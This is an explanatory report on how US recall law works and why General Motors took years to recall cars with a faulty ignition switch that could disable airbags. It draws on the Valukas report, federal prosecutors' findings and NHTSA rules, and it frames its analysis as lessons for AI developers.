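# Why carmakers delayed recalls despite internal evidence of danger, and what this suggests for AI developers

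## What must a carmaker do when it finds a dangerous fault, and how is delay measured?

In a recall, a carmaker formally notifies the regulator and owners that a product has a safety defect, and offers a free remedy. In the United States the regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation. The system depends heavily on firms reporting faults in their own products, and two firms are standard examples of how it can fail. General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Takata, a Japanese airbag supplier, sold inflators for some fifteen years while falsifying the tests that showed they could fail. People inside both firms had evidence of danger long before owners heard of it. Why the firms did not act sooner also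 matters to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who likewise judge the danger of their own products from their own tests.

### What counts as a safety defect

The duty to recall comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The Act's definition of a defect includes any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials, but a carmaker must recall only if the defect bears on safety. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with GM restates the two kinds of safety risk the Act covers. One is an unreasonable risk of accidents arising from the vehicle's design, construction or performance, and the other is an unreasonable risk of death or injury once an accident happens. GM's switch could create both risks, because it could cut the engine at speed and stop the airbags from inflating in a crash.

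Congress set no minimum number of crashes or failure rate for a risk to count as "unreasonable", so somebody has to judge. In a rule on civil penalties in the Federal Register (2016), NHTSA said that a fault can carry a high risk before it has hurt anyone, especially when few vehicles have it. The agency declined a request from a trade group, the Association of Global Automakers, to count the absence of injuries in a maker's favour when weighing that risk.

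### The five-day rule and its weak point

The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, section 30118(c) of Title 49, requires a carmaker to notify the government, owners and dealers if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect relates to safety. Section 30119(c) gives the maker a "reasonable time" to do so from when it "first decides" that such a defect exists. NHTSA set that time at five working days after the maker determines that a defect is safety related, in section 573.6(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015). The first report need only identify the maker and the vehicles and describe the defect and its risk; details of the remedy can follow. The remedy must be free, but the maker chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price less depreciation.

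NHTSA can also make the judgement itself. It publishes an initial decision, hears the maker's arguments, and may then issue a final decision and order a recall. But carmakers start most recalls, often after discussions with NHTSA, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The maker has the design drawings, the warranty claims and the engineers, while NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation had 41 people in 2015 to cover the whole American fleet. O. Kevin Vincent, then the agency's chief counsel, told industry lawyers, "We don't have analysts, but your clients do," as the research firm Safety Research & Strategies reported.

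The rule is weak because the five days begin only after the maker has learned of the fault and decided that it is dangerous. On a literal reading, a firm that has not yet decided has no deadline, even if it takes years. A committee can put off the deadline by asking for another round of tests, and nobody on it has to lie or hide a document.

NHTSA starts counting earlier than the carmaker would. In its 2016 penalty rule, it described the deadline as five working days after a maker "knew or should have known" of the defect. That phrase appears in neither section 30118(c) nor section 573.6(b); it is the agency's reading of the duty. NHTSA was already relying on it in 2010, in a demand letter to Toyota over sticking accelerator pedals. Toyota had issued a repair instruction in 31 European countries on September 29, 2009. NHTSA took the instruction as evidence that Toyota had by then determined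 that a defect existed, and argued that the company knew or should have known that some 2.3 million American vehicles had the same or very similar pedals.

The agency has also tried to rule out specific excuses for delay. Vincent warned the lawyers, in Safety Research & Strategies' paraphrase, that a manufacturer cannot put off a finding while a problem moves through several committees. The 2014 order forbids GM to postpone a recall meeting on the grounds that it has not yet found a defect's precise cause or a remedy. In the penalty rule, NHTSA refused to count a good-faith disagreement about whether a defect exists as a reason to lower a penalty.

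NHTSA also softened its position on whose knowledge counts as the firm's. In September 2015 it proposed to treat a company as knowing everything any employee knew, even if the employee had not told a decision maker, so slow internal reporting would have been no excuse. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers objected that firms need time to investigate and that NHTSA should ask whether their procedures were reasonable. In the final rule, NHTSA said only that it "may" attribute employees' knowledge to the firm. It said it would consider whether the firm had designed its process to get information to decision makers in time, had trained people in it, and had followed it in the case at hand. This is a sensible compromise, though a firm can still argue that warnings scattered among its employees should not count as its own knowledge.

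Courts have mattered most on an earlier question, whether the government can prove a safety defect at all. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a 1977 case about a steering part called the pitman arm, the majority of the appeals court concluded that the government should have won without a trial. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1983), the government alleged that GM knew that 1.1 million of its 1980 "X-cars" had brakes that locked the rear wheels too early. When that dispute reached the appeals court in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors* (1988), the judges contrasted it sharply with the older cases, in which the government had presented many broken wheels and failed steering arms. In the X-car case, the government relied on circumstantial evidence of how the cars behaved. A carmaker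 can more easily claim that it could not have known about a fault if the fault leaves no broken part behind.

Few carmakers have recently gone to court over whether they recalled too late. GM admitted in 2014 that it had broken the five-day rule and paid $35 million, then the maximum for a related series of violations. The maximum rose to $105 million in 2016. In November 2024 NHTSA announced a $165 million penalty against Ford, its second largest after Takata's, for recalling defective rearview cameras too late and giving incomplete recall information. Ford received its first warranty claims in early 2020, a company committee met on the problem in May, and the recall came in September, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls* (2024). A delay of months can therefore be costly. But both cases ended in consent orders, which are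 negotiated settlements, so no court ruled on the date by which either firm should have known of the defect.

### Recalls and service bulletins

A carmaker that knows of a problem can take a milder step than a recall by issuing a service bulletin, which advises dealers how to handle the problem when a car comes in. A bulletin alone does not require the carmaker to notify owners or provide a free remedy, as a recall does, so an owner who never visits a dealer may never learn of the problem.

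Hyundai's handling of its Genesis sedan in 2013 shows how a recall can follow a bulletin to dealers. Incompatible brake fluid could corrode parts of the brake system and weaken the brakes. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that Hyundai sent dealers a bulletin in March advising them to replace the fluid. Hyundai recalled about 43,500 cars in October, after NHTSA had opened an investigation. Consumers reported six collisions and no deaths. Hyundai evidently had a remedy for the fluid by March, so a lack of technical understanding can hardly explain the seven-month delay before the recall.

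A bulletin is a proper way to handle a minor fault such as a rattling trim panel. When the fault is dangerous, a bulletin lets a firm act on it without settling whether it is a safety defect. Bulletins also leave a dated record, and makers must send copies to NHTSA. The agency stated in its penalty rule that communications to dealers, or orders for replacement parts, can show that a firm already knew about the fault.

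### What NHTSA sees, and when

Under the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act of 2000, makers must send NHTSA early warning reports every quarter, so the agency does not have to wait for a maker to declare a defect. The reports give the number of warranty claims, consumer complaints, property damage claims and dealer reports a maker received for particular components. They also contain records of individual incidents, including all claims of death or injury and field reports from sources other than dealers. NHTSA can trace an incident record to a particular vehicle, but it cannot do that with a count unless it asks the maker for more information.

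The reports are much weaker than they sound. The fullest account is *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Makers sort incidents into 24 broad codes, while an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components. A fault in an airbag part inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or electrical system. Some makers wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire". The head of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation told the auditors that the office relied on an "honor system", and NHTSA had never used its power to inspect makers' records for compliance. The U.S. Department of Transportation found that Honda failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims between 2003 and 2014. Even accurate figures can arrive months after the events. Scovel, the department's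 inspector general, told the Senate in *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects* (2015) that the staff who propose investigations relied less on the data because of this delay.

Complaints from drivers were the office's main source instead. It received nearly 78,000 in 2014, and a first screening set aside about 90 percent. Screeners compared the rest with other data and proposed an investigation where they saw a pattern. The chiefs of the investigative divisions then recommended that the director open an investigation, decline, or refer the proposal to a panel. A separate staff of 20 examined whether the fault warranted a recall, but only after an investigation had opened. This was the process in 2015, and by then the office had already missed the fault in GM's switch.

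### Three kinds of delay

The recall report is a starting point for measuring a carmaker's delay. Section 573.6(c)(6) requires a chronology of the main events behind the carmaker's determination, including warranty claims and field reports and the dates they arrived. The carmaker compiles this chronology, so it chooses which event comes first. NHTSA can test the account by opening a "timeliness query", an investigation into when a carmaker made its decision and when it reported.

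This report distinguishes three kinds of delay, because a single total would not show where the time went. Recognition delay is the time from the first internal evidence of a fault to the firm's understanding that it is dangerous. Decision delay is the time from that understanding to a decision to act. Disclosure delay is the time from that same understanding to when the firm tells the regulator or the public.

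In an invented example, a carmaker sells cars with a brake hose that cracks in cold weather. On February 8, 2021, a field report describes the first cracked hose. More reports arrive over the following year, and the firm treats them as a minor warranty problem. On February 8, 2022, its engineers conclude from a test that a cracked hose can leave a driver without front brakes. A committee discusses cost and asks for more data before voting for a recall on August 8. The firm reports the fault to NHTSA on August 12.

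| Kind of delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | February 8, 2021: first cracked hose | February 8, 2022: engineers see the danger | 12 months |
| Decision | February 8, 2022: engineers see the danger | August 8, 2022: committee votes for a recall | 6 months |
| Disclosure | February 8, 2022: engineers see the danger | August 12, 2022: report to NHTSA | 6 months and 4 days |

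Decision and disclosure delay overlap by six months here, so adding up the last column would count those months twice. The total is 18 months and 4 days. One can also change without the other. If the committee had voted in April but kept quiet until new hoses were ready in August, decision delay would have fallen to two months and disclosure delay would have stayed the same.

By its own count, this firm obeyed the law, since it reported four working days after the vote. NHTSA could answer that the report was due on February 15, or earlier if a competent maker would have run the test sooner. The date on which the firm understood the danger is the hardest to establish. Suppose an engineer had written in August 2021 that the hose could make a driver lose the brakes, and the memo had stayed in a file. Counting from the memo, recognition took six months and the decision took twelve, whereas counting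 from the test, recognition took twelve months and the decision six. Which date to use depends on whether one employee's understanding counts as the firm's, a question NHTSA left to its own discretion in 2016.

The distinction matters because a measure that shortens one kind of delay may not shorten another. Reducing recognition delay requires better tests, data that people in different departments can see, and engineers who know how the whole system should behave. A heavier fine may persuade a firm to pay for these things, but it does not help engineers work out whether a cracked hose is dangerous. When engineers already understand the fault and nobody acts, more testing can lengthen the delay by giving a committee another reason to wait. A deadline and a named person with the authority to decide would help more. NHTSA's 2014 order to GM addressed both problems by requiring better data analysis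 and fewer steps before a recall decision. Disclosure delay is the hardest to fix from inside the firm, since the people who would have to carry out the reform may be the ones keeping quiet. Fixing it takes outside pressure: a legal duty with penalties, a regulator that reads the firm's records, and protection for employees who speak up.

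## What did GM know about its ignition switch, and when?

The ignition switch that GM put into its small cars of the early 2000s, chiefly the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, was too easy to turn. Most of what the public knows about it comes from two investigations. GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas, whose team interviewed more than 230 witnesses for his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York then drew up a statement of facts, which GM admitted was true, and attached it to its *Verified Complaint* (2015). Insurance Journal (2014) noted that Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, a firm that already worked for GM, and safety campaigners called his report a whitewash. But the two accounts agree on the main events.

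### How a loose key could disable an airbag

When an ignition key is in the Run position, the engine and all the electrical systems work, while in Accessory the radio works but the engine does not. Inside GM's switch, a spring pressed a small pin, the detent plunger, into a notch to hold the key in each position. If the plunger was too short or the spring too weak, a driver's knee could knock the key out of Run, and so could a heavy key ring when the car hit a bump. The key's shape made this worse, because the ring hung from a long slot in the key's head and could slide to one end, where its weight had more leverage.

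Engineers measure a switch's resistance to turning as torque, in newton-centimeters (N-cm). One N-cm is the twist from a force of one newton, about the weight of a small apple, acting one centimeter from the axis. GM's target for turning the key from Run to Accessory was 20 N-cm, plus or minus 5, so no switch should have measured less than 15. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014) cites a reading of 9.5 N-cm in February 2002 from the Valukas report. McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014), a set of exhibits for a House hearing, lists measurements of 9.24 N-cm for a 2005 Cobalt switch and 17.57 for a new replacement part. If a key ring pulls two centimeters from the axis, a switch at the 15 N-cm minimum holds against 7.5 newtons, while the 2005 switch would have turned at about 4.6.

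When the key slipped out of the Run position while the car was moving, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that senses a crash and fires the airbags also lost power. If the car then hit something, the result could be a non-deployment, a crash in which an airbag should have inflated but did not.

In the Cobalt, the same module also recorded the "power mode", meaning whether the switch was in Run, Accessory or Off at the time of a crash. The Ion's module could not record anything once the power was lost, so investigators of the earliest fatal crashes had no record of the switch's position.

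### A part approved below its specification

GM began designing the switch in 1997 as a cheaper, more reliable part that several models could share. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for it, later testified that he had first tried to make the switches easier to turn, according to the Toledo Blade's *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014). He soon turned most of his attention to faults in the electrical half of the switch.

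The supplier, Delphi, tested early versions of the switch in 2001 and early 2002, and they repeatedly scored "Not OK" on torque. A GM report on the pre-production Ion noted "low detent plunger force" in July 2001. The Lincoln Daily News (2014) reported that GM closed that item in November on the grounds that newer parts had solved the problem. But many switches in a December batch also failed the torque test. In February 2002 a Delphi engineer told DeGiorgio that a stiffer detent might crack parts, wear out early and interfere with the electrical functions. DeGiorgio replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told Delphi to "maintain present course". In March he recommended the same switch for the Cobalt. GM approved the part in May, and the first Ion came off the assembly line in August.

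Delphi's predecessor on the project, Eaton, had also designed a version with a longer plunger in 2001. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) criticized Valukas for never establishing who chose the short plunger over the long one. The criticism is fair because that choice came before the other mistakes.

Before GM sold its first Ion, some of its employees knew that the switch turned too easily. Nobody could tell from a low torque reading alone that people might die. But the U.S. Attorney's Office found that by 2001, also before the first sale, certain GM employees understood that the airbag module would shut down if the switch left Run. The engineers who later investigated the stalls did not connect the two facts.

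### Stalling complaints and advice to dealers, 2003–2005

Customers began to complain almost as soon as the Ion went on sale. GM employees who drove early Ions and Cobalts also reported stalls, and some traced the problem to the key. In November 2004, engineers working on a sporty version of the Cobalt told DeGiorgio that it had stalled on the test track. That month GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries over five years into changes for new cars. It closed the first in March 2005 without changing anything, because none of the remedies was "an acceptable business case". The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager disagreed. Although he was not thinking of the airbags, he thought that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that cost should not decide the matter.

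On February 28, 2005, GM sent its dealers a notice that described the switch's low torque, used the word "stall" and suggested that customers take unneeded items off their key chains. Valukas pointed out that the notice did not go to owners. In June, two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM then told the press that a driver could "in rare cases" cut the engine by bumping the key, and told a newspaper that it did not consider this a safety issue. A columnist at the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* found that claim "pretty funny".

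GM followed with a formal service bulletin in December 2005. It offered customers who complained a plastic insert that turned the slot in the key's head into a small hole, which kept the key ring from sliding to one side. The bulletin no longer used the word "stall". A senior manager left it out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, and a dealer who searched for that word would not have found the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the insert between 2005 and 2014, roughly one for every 3,200 cars that GM recalled in February 2014.

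GM's engineers had an argument for treating stalls as an inconvenience. In May 2004 the company gave NHTSA a demonstration meant to show that a driver could still control a stalled car. The agency agreed that stalls were not always safety defects, but it did not promise to excuse them. The Center for Auto Safety counted more than 300 safety recalls for stalling, and noted that a federal court had ruled against GM in 1976 over a part that could stop the engine. GM undercut its own position in March 2010, when it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. The ignition switch could disable power steering and much else, but GM did not recall it for another four years.

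### The hidden change of 2006

In late 2005, DeGiorgio began discussing a stronger spring and plunger with Delphi. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Document Binder Index* (2014) dates GM's approval of the new part to April 25, 2006, and production began after June 26. The new switch used the long-plunger design from five years earlier and cost GM nothing extra, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014).

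DeGiorgio kept the same part number for the redesigned switch, against GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell an old switch from a new one without taking it apart. The plungers inside were clearly different heights. McSwain Engineering measured 3.68 mm in a 2005 switch, 4.77 mm in one built in March 2007 and 5.08 mm in one from a 2008 car. The new switch still barely met the specification, if it met it at all. Delphi told Congress that most of the redesigned switches it tested measured 15 N-cm or less, according to Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*.

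The change protected buyers of new cars but not existing owners. It also misled GM's later investigators, who could not see why older Cobalts had a problem that newer ones lacked. When colleagues asked DeGiorgio in 2009 and afterwards whether the switch had changed, he told them it had not. Fortune (2014) reported that he has said under oath that he does not remember authorizing the change or keeping the same part number. Whether he meant to hide the change is disputed. GM did have some records of it, including a March 2007 note, made during an inquiry into another Ion problem, that he had increased the plunger's force in April 2006. An investigator who found that note could have solved the puzzle years earlier.

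### Outsiders find the cause, 2007

People had already died by the time the new switch went into production. An Ion driver died in July 2004 in a crash in which her airbags did not inflate, and an Ion passenger died in a similar crash that November. In July 2005, a 16-year-old died in Maryland in a 2005 Cobalt, and this time the module had recorded the power mode as Accessory.

Two more teenagers died in October 2006 when a 2005 Cobalt crashed in Wisconsin. Keith Young, a state trooper, examined the wreck and wrote in a February 2007 report that the switch "appeared to have been in the accessory position" and that this had kept the airbags from inflating. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April, citing a service bulletin that GM had sent to its dealers. Young and the researchers worked from the wrecked car, without GM's design files. GM had a copy of Young's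 report in its files from 2007, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

NHTSA asked GM that spring about the high number of complaints that airbags had not deployed in Cobalts and Ions. GM told an airbag engineer to track such crashes. In May its Product Investigations group, which dealt with possible safety problems in cars already on the road, put the matter on the agenda of its first-stage review, but then did no follow-up work.

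The regulator also missed the connection. At a U.S. House hearing in April 2014, David Friedman, then NHTSA's acting head, said that one of the agency's crash reports had named the ignition switch as one of two possible reasons the airbags had not deployed. The other was that the car had hit yielding trees, which might have softened the impact. Friedman conceded that NHTSA had misunderstood how the Cobalt's airbag system worked. That only partly excuses GM's staff, because GM had designed the car and could look up what its airbag module did when the power failed.

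### From the power mode to the switch, 2009–2011

In September 2008 two people died in a 2006 Cobalt whose airbags failed to inflate. GM sent the airbag module to its supplier, which reported in May 2009 that the power mode had read Off at one point during the crash, one of two possible explanations for the failure. The supplier gave GM the finding in writing and explained it at a meeting whose attendees included the airbag engineer, a member of Product Investigations and an in-house lawyer.

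A grandmother and her 13-year-old granddaughter died in a Pennsylvania crash in April 2009 with the switch in Accessory, and a nursing student died in a Tennessee crash the following winter with the power mode at Off. In early 2011 a GM engineer told the company's legal staff that the Tennessee car's module had shut down because the switch was not in Run. Valukas told the Senate that by 2011 GM's people knew of a pattern and knew the switch might be to blame (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). GM's outside lawyers warned that the company could face punitive damages for leaving the problem alone so long.

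In July 2011 GM's lawyers took the unusual step of calling a meeting with Product Investigations. The airbag engineer showed photographs of three of the worst crashes and pointed out that in many of the cases the power mode was Accessory or Off. The group assigned an investigator, who had made little progress by March 2012.

The group still did not know why the modules had recorded the switches as out of the Run position. Its investigator and others suspected an electrical fault, a "bounce" that made the module register the wrong position when the switch might never have moved. GM's own records of low torque suggested a simpler explanation, that the switches had turned too easily, but the investigators had not yet matched those records to the crashes.

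### The salvage yard and the twenty months that followed

In late March 2012, a group of GM engineers went to a salvage yard to look for the electrical fault, and one of them happened to notice how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt. They got scales for weighing fish from a bait and tackle shop and measured the force needed to turn the key in several cars. An electrical engineer in the group then searched GM's records and found the customer complaints and the 2005 bulletin. The next day he told his boss that the switch was probably the root cause, and his boss told a senior manager in Product Investigations and the company's safety lawyer.

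On May 22, 2012, the engineers went back to a salvage yard with proper instruments. In most of the cars they tested from model years 2003 to 2007, the switch fell below the torque specification. Switches from cars built after some point in 2006 met it. GM ran no further tests of other explanations, and prosecutors treat this as the point when certain GM staff knew of a safety defect.

GM did not tell NHTSA and the public until February 2014, about 20 months later by the prosecutors' count. According to an executive's explanation reported by the U.S. Attorney's Office, staff used the meetings in between to choose a remedy and decide exactly which cars to recall, not to find the cause. Some wanted to wait until GM had enough parts in stock and a complete explanation of why newer cars were unaffected. Under current law, a carmaker does not need any of this before it reports a defect.

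DeGiorgio could have given the missing account in early 2012, when the investigator asked him about changes to the switch, but he denied any that mattered. The answer came from a lawsuit over the death of a 29-year-old woman in Georgia in her 2005 Cobalt. An expert working for her family's lawyer had taken switches apart and X-rayed them. On April 29, 2013, the lawyer showed DeGiorgio the images at a deposition, a sworn interview before trial. They showed a short plunger in the woman's car and a longer one in a later Cobalt. DeGiorgio denied knowing of any change that would explain the difference. The next day he took apart two switches and saw the same difference, and he has since acknowledged realizing that he must have been the engineer responsible.

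GM still did not start a recall. It hired its own expert, who had confirmed the difference by July, and then waited until late October for Delphi's documents. In June a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a 2007 Cobalt with its power mode at Accessory. GM put the matter into its formal recall process on November 5, after about 804 days of investigation, and three vice presidents voted for a recall on January 31, 2014.

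Valukas found that GM took another 10 months to begin the recall after the expert's discovery, though the time between the deposition and the first recall notice was actually a little over nine months. During that period GM no longer had its best excuse, that its investigators did not understand why only some cars were affected. They had had the explanation since April 2013 and were waiting for someone to document it.

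### The recalls

The first notice, on February 7, 2014, covered the 2005–2007 Cobalt and the 2007 Pontiac G5, about 619,000 vehicles according to NHTSA's record. GM left out the Ion, the first model to use the switch. Some staff believed differences in the Ion's electronics and the position of its switch made it safer. Others blamed an investigator's mistake in collecting the Ion's crash data. The press criticized the omission heavily, and on February 25 GM added the Ion and three other models, another 748,024 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014).

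On March 28 GM added 823,788 newer cars to the recall because mechanics might have fitted them with old switches during repairs. This brought the American total to 2,190,934, according to NHTSA. Such mix-ups were hard to detect because the old and new switches had the same part number.

### Why the death counts differ

In April 2014 GM counted 13 deaths in 31 frontal crashes, according to *GM Warranty Claims for Ignition Switch Defects on Recalled Vehicles* (2014), by the Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By September 2015 the company had acknowledged 15 deaths. GM included only crashes where the switch may have caused or contributed to a frontal airbag's failure to deploy. That excludes people who died because the car stalled, in crashes where a frontal airbag wasn't expected to inflate.

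Counting only crashes in which airbags failed can exclude other crashes linked to the switch, such as the one in Georgia. The car's switch was in Accessory, and the family claimed that the driver had lost power steering and then control, but nobody alleged that the frontal airbag should have inflated. The Center for Auto Safety gave another example, a mother and her four-year-old daughter whom floodwater swept off the road in 2004 after their Ion stalled. It argued that GM and Valukas had limited the count of victims by treating the fault only as an airbag defect.

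Valukas left the courts and the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to decide which crashes the switch had caused. Feinberg ran a compensation fund that GM paid for but did not control, and the fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Its criteria covered passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars as well as drivers, and allowed circumstantial evidence when a car or its data no longer existed.

GM's 15 is best read as the minimum number of people the switch killed. The fund's 124 could be too high or too low. It may include some deaths the switch did not cause, because the fund required less proof than a court would, and it omits victims whose families never filed a claim or had no evidence left. The Center for Auto Safety also cited 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA on the recalled models, but these were claims of every kind, and most may have been unrelated to the switch.

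### How much of the delay was recognition?

The table divides GM's delay into recognition, decision and disclosure. It uses July 2001, when GM noted the weak plunger in its own report, as the date of the first internal evidence, and compares three possible dates for when GM understood the danger.

| Kind of delay | Understood in March 2005 (stalling alone is dangerous) | Understood in February 2007 (trooper's report) | Understood in May 2012 (prosecutors' view) |
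|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, from July 2001 | 3 years 8 months | 5 years 7 months | 10 years 10 months |
| Decision, to January 31, 2014 | 8 years 10 months | 6 years 11 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Disclosure, to February 7, 2014 | 8 years 11 months | 7 years | 1 year 8 months |

May 2012 is the safest date for when GM knew, because by then its engineers had both the theory and the measurements, and its safety director and safety lawyer had heard the theory. If we use that date, about 86 percent of the time between the first evidence and the recall notice passed before GM recognized the problem. The 2007 date assumes that GM understood a document because it was in the company's files. The 2005 date depends on whether losing power steering and brakes on the road was dangerous enough by itself. One manager thought so at the time, and GM's power steering recall of 2010 suggests that he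 was right. But Valukas, as quoted in Electronic Design, called the 2007 finding "the correct answer that GM engineers did not accept until January 2014". Prosecutors needed only to show that certain people knew, and the evidence from the salvage yards supports their case.

GM also disclosed the problem in parts. It told dealers in February 2005, and the press that June, that a key could accidentally shut off the engine. Until February 2014, it withheld the fact that this could disable the airbags, and it never corrected its statement that the problem was not a safety issue. Meanwhile, its dealers kept selling used cars with the old switch. From spring 2012 to spring 2013, about 800 people bought one with a GM certificate stating that the ignition system had passed inspection.

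## How did GM's committees turn a known fault into years of inaction?

Three vice presidents had to vote for a recall before anyone at GM could report a safety defect to NHTSA. In the summer of 2005, the faulty switch came before a group that could have begun the process of referring it to them, but the vice presidents did not vote until January 31, 2014. Valukas wrote that in between, "group after group and committee after committee" failed to act or acted too slowly (quoted in The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*). The committee structure explains the first decade of delay well but the last 20 months poorly.

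### The route to a recall

GM had one process for changing cars it was still building and another for handling problems in cars already on the road. Only the second could lead to a recall. The table draws on accounts by Valukas and the U.S. Attorney's Office.

| Body | Job | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Problem Resolution Tracking System | Log an engineering problem and follow it until someone closes it | None of its own; engineers used it to propose changes |
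| Current Production Improvement Team, and Vehicle and Process Integration Review (VAPIR) | Weigh changes to cars in production | Accept or reject a change to new cars |
| Product Investigations | Investigate possible safety problems in cars already sold | Bring a case to the Investigation Status Review |
| Investigation Status Review | Hear cases each week, with one official each from quality, safety and legal | Send a case on toward a recall, or stop it |
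| Field Performance Evaluation Team | Gather what GM would need to carry out a recall | None over whether to recall |
| Field Performance Evaluation Review Committee | Judge whether the fault is a safety defect | Recommend |
| Executive Field Action Decision Committee | Three vice presidents make the final judgement | Order a recall |

The executive committee usually decided within about a week of the two bodies below it taking up a case.

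### Convenience and the cost test

GM logged the Cobalt's stalls in its tracking system in late 2004 as a non-safety issue. Its staff saw them as a matter of "customer convenience", in Valukas's phrase, because a driver whose engine cut out could still steer to the side of the road. This label determined what the committees would argue about, because a carmaker must remedy a safety defect whatever the cost but can weigh the cost of fixing an annoyance against the benefit.

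A convenience problem could get little scrutiny at GM, as one early entry shows. General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), a set of slides prepared for its recall committees, lists an entry from October 29, 2004, about a key that turned with little effort and "may turn while driving". GM closed it without action, under a code meaning that the part had met its requirements. In 2012, GM's engineers established in one day at a salvage yard that most of the switches from those years had not.

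According to Valukas, GM put engineers from across the car's systems on VAPIR so that someone would notice when a problem in one part affected another. The committee should therefore have been well placed to catch a switch that disabled the airbags. On March 1, 2005, it saw a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. The engineers on the case did not raise the airbag failure because they did not understand that turning the key to Accessory would cause it, and VAPIR's specialists did not catch it either.

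The engineers rejected every proposal in that first inquiry because each would take too long, cost too much and still not rule out an accidental turn of the key. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing in April 2014, a member quoted GM's reasons, including that "tooling cost and piece prices are too high".

A second inquiry opened in May 2005, when a quality manager pointed out that GM was having to buy back Cobalts from customers. This time the engineers decided to give the 2007 model a key with a small hole for the ring instead of a long slot. The change would have cost less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the shutoffs, but they dropped it too. GM finally adopted the new key in 2009 for the 2010 Cobalt. An engineer involved wrote that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea".

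A stronger switch would have cost GM little. *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (The Truth About Cars, 2014), which analysed 619 pages of GM's engineering papers, estimated that the stronger switch GM adopted in 2006 cost under a dollar more per car, plus $400,000 for tooling. Automotive News Europe reported no extra cost. Spread over the roughly 248,000 Cobalts and G5s of the 2007 model year sold in the United States, the tooling would have added about $1.60 to each. By the end of 2013, GM expected a recall of 778,563 cars to cost $41.3 million, or about $53 a car. The engineers in 2005 had no reason to include the cost of a recall in their calculation, because they had already agreed that the fault was not a safety matter.

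Valukas told the Senate that this focus on cost came from the failure to see a safety defect. Concern about cost may also have contributed to that failure. GM had a financial interest in treating stalls as harmless, and in 2004 it was arguing to NHTSA that they were. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager put safety ahead of cost but lost the argument. The decision not to label the fault a safety defect was therefore a contested judgement that also saved GM money.

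### Quick in 2005, off the agenda in 2012

According to General Motors' slides, Product Investigations opened a case on June 23, 2005, about stalls in cars already sold, and closed it on June 28. Insurance Journal reported that Product Investigations' staff had tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. Officials at the Investigation Status Review decided that stalling posed no safety concern and stopped the case. The U.S. Attorney's Office found no sign that any of them realised the airbags would lose power. The case resulted in the bulletin to dealers about key inserts.

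The recall process was fast in 2005 but led to the wrong decision. Over the next eight years, the problem came back to the Investigation Status Review's agenda only once, in May 2007, and nobody followed up.

After GM's lawyers pressed for action, Product Investigations assigned an investigator on August 24, 2011. GM's summary of the following two years lists management updates, two "Red X" studies (a statistical method for isolating a dominant cause), a design-quality project and an outside consultant's analysis. In May 2012 the company's safety lawyer asked a vice president to push the case forward as its "Executive Champion". At the first meeting, an electrical engineer argued that the loose switch was disabling the airbags, and the champion encouraged a more scientific test, which the engineers completed a week later. Other executives later took over the role, and the meetings continued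 at long intervals into 2013, but nobody sent the case to the Investigation Status Review.

The number of committees does not easily explain the contrast with 2005. Staff took the case to the review promptly then, when they thought the fault was an inconvenience, but kept it out of the review for another 17 months once they knew that people were dying.

GM's figures also suggest that the formal process was not usually slow. On November 7, 2013, the company told NHTSA that in 2012 issues spent an average of 33 days under investigation before entering the recall process, and another 13 awaiting a decision. The ignition switch spent about 804 days in the first stage and 87 in the second. GM chose the 2012 averages to reassure a regulator that had complained of its slowness, and they count only faults that ended in a recall, so they leave out any dangerous fault that nobody put forward. But they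 show that GM's committees could act within weeks.

### More study for the vice presidents

When the switch entered the process on November 5, 2013, GM planned to put it before the vice presidents on November 18. An assistant to the official who ran the process called the issue complex and suggested December 3 instead, and GM then postponed the meeting to December 17. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, everyone involved understood by then that a recall was inevitable.

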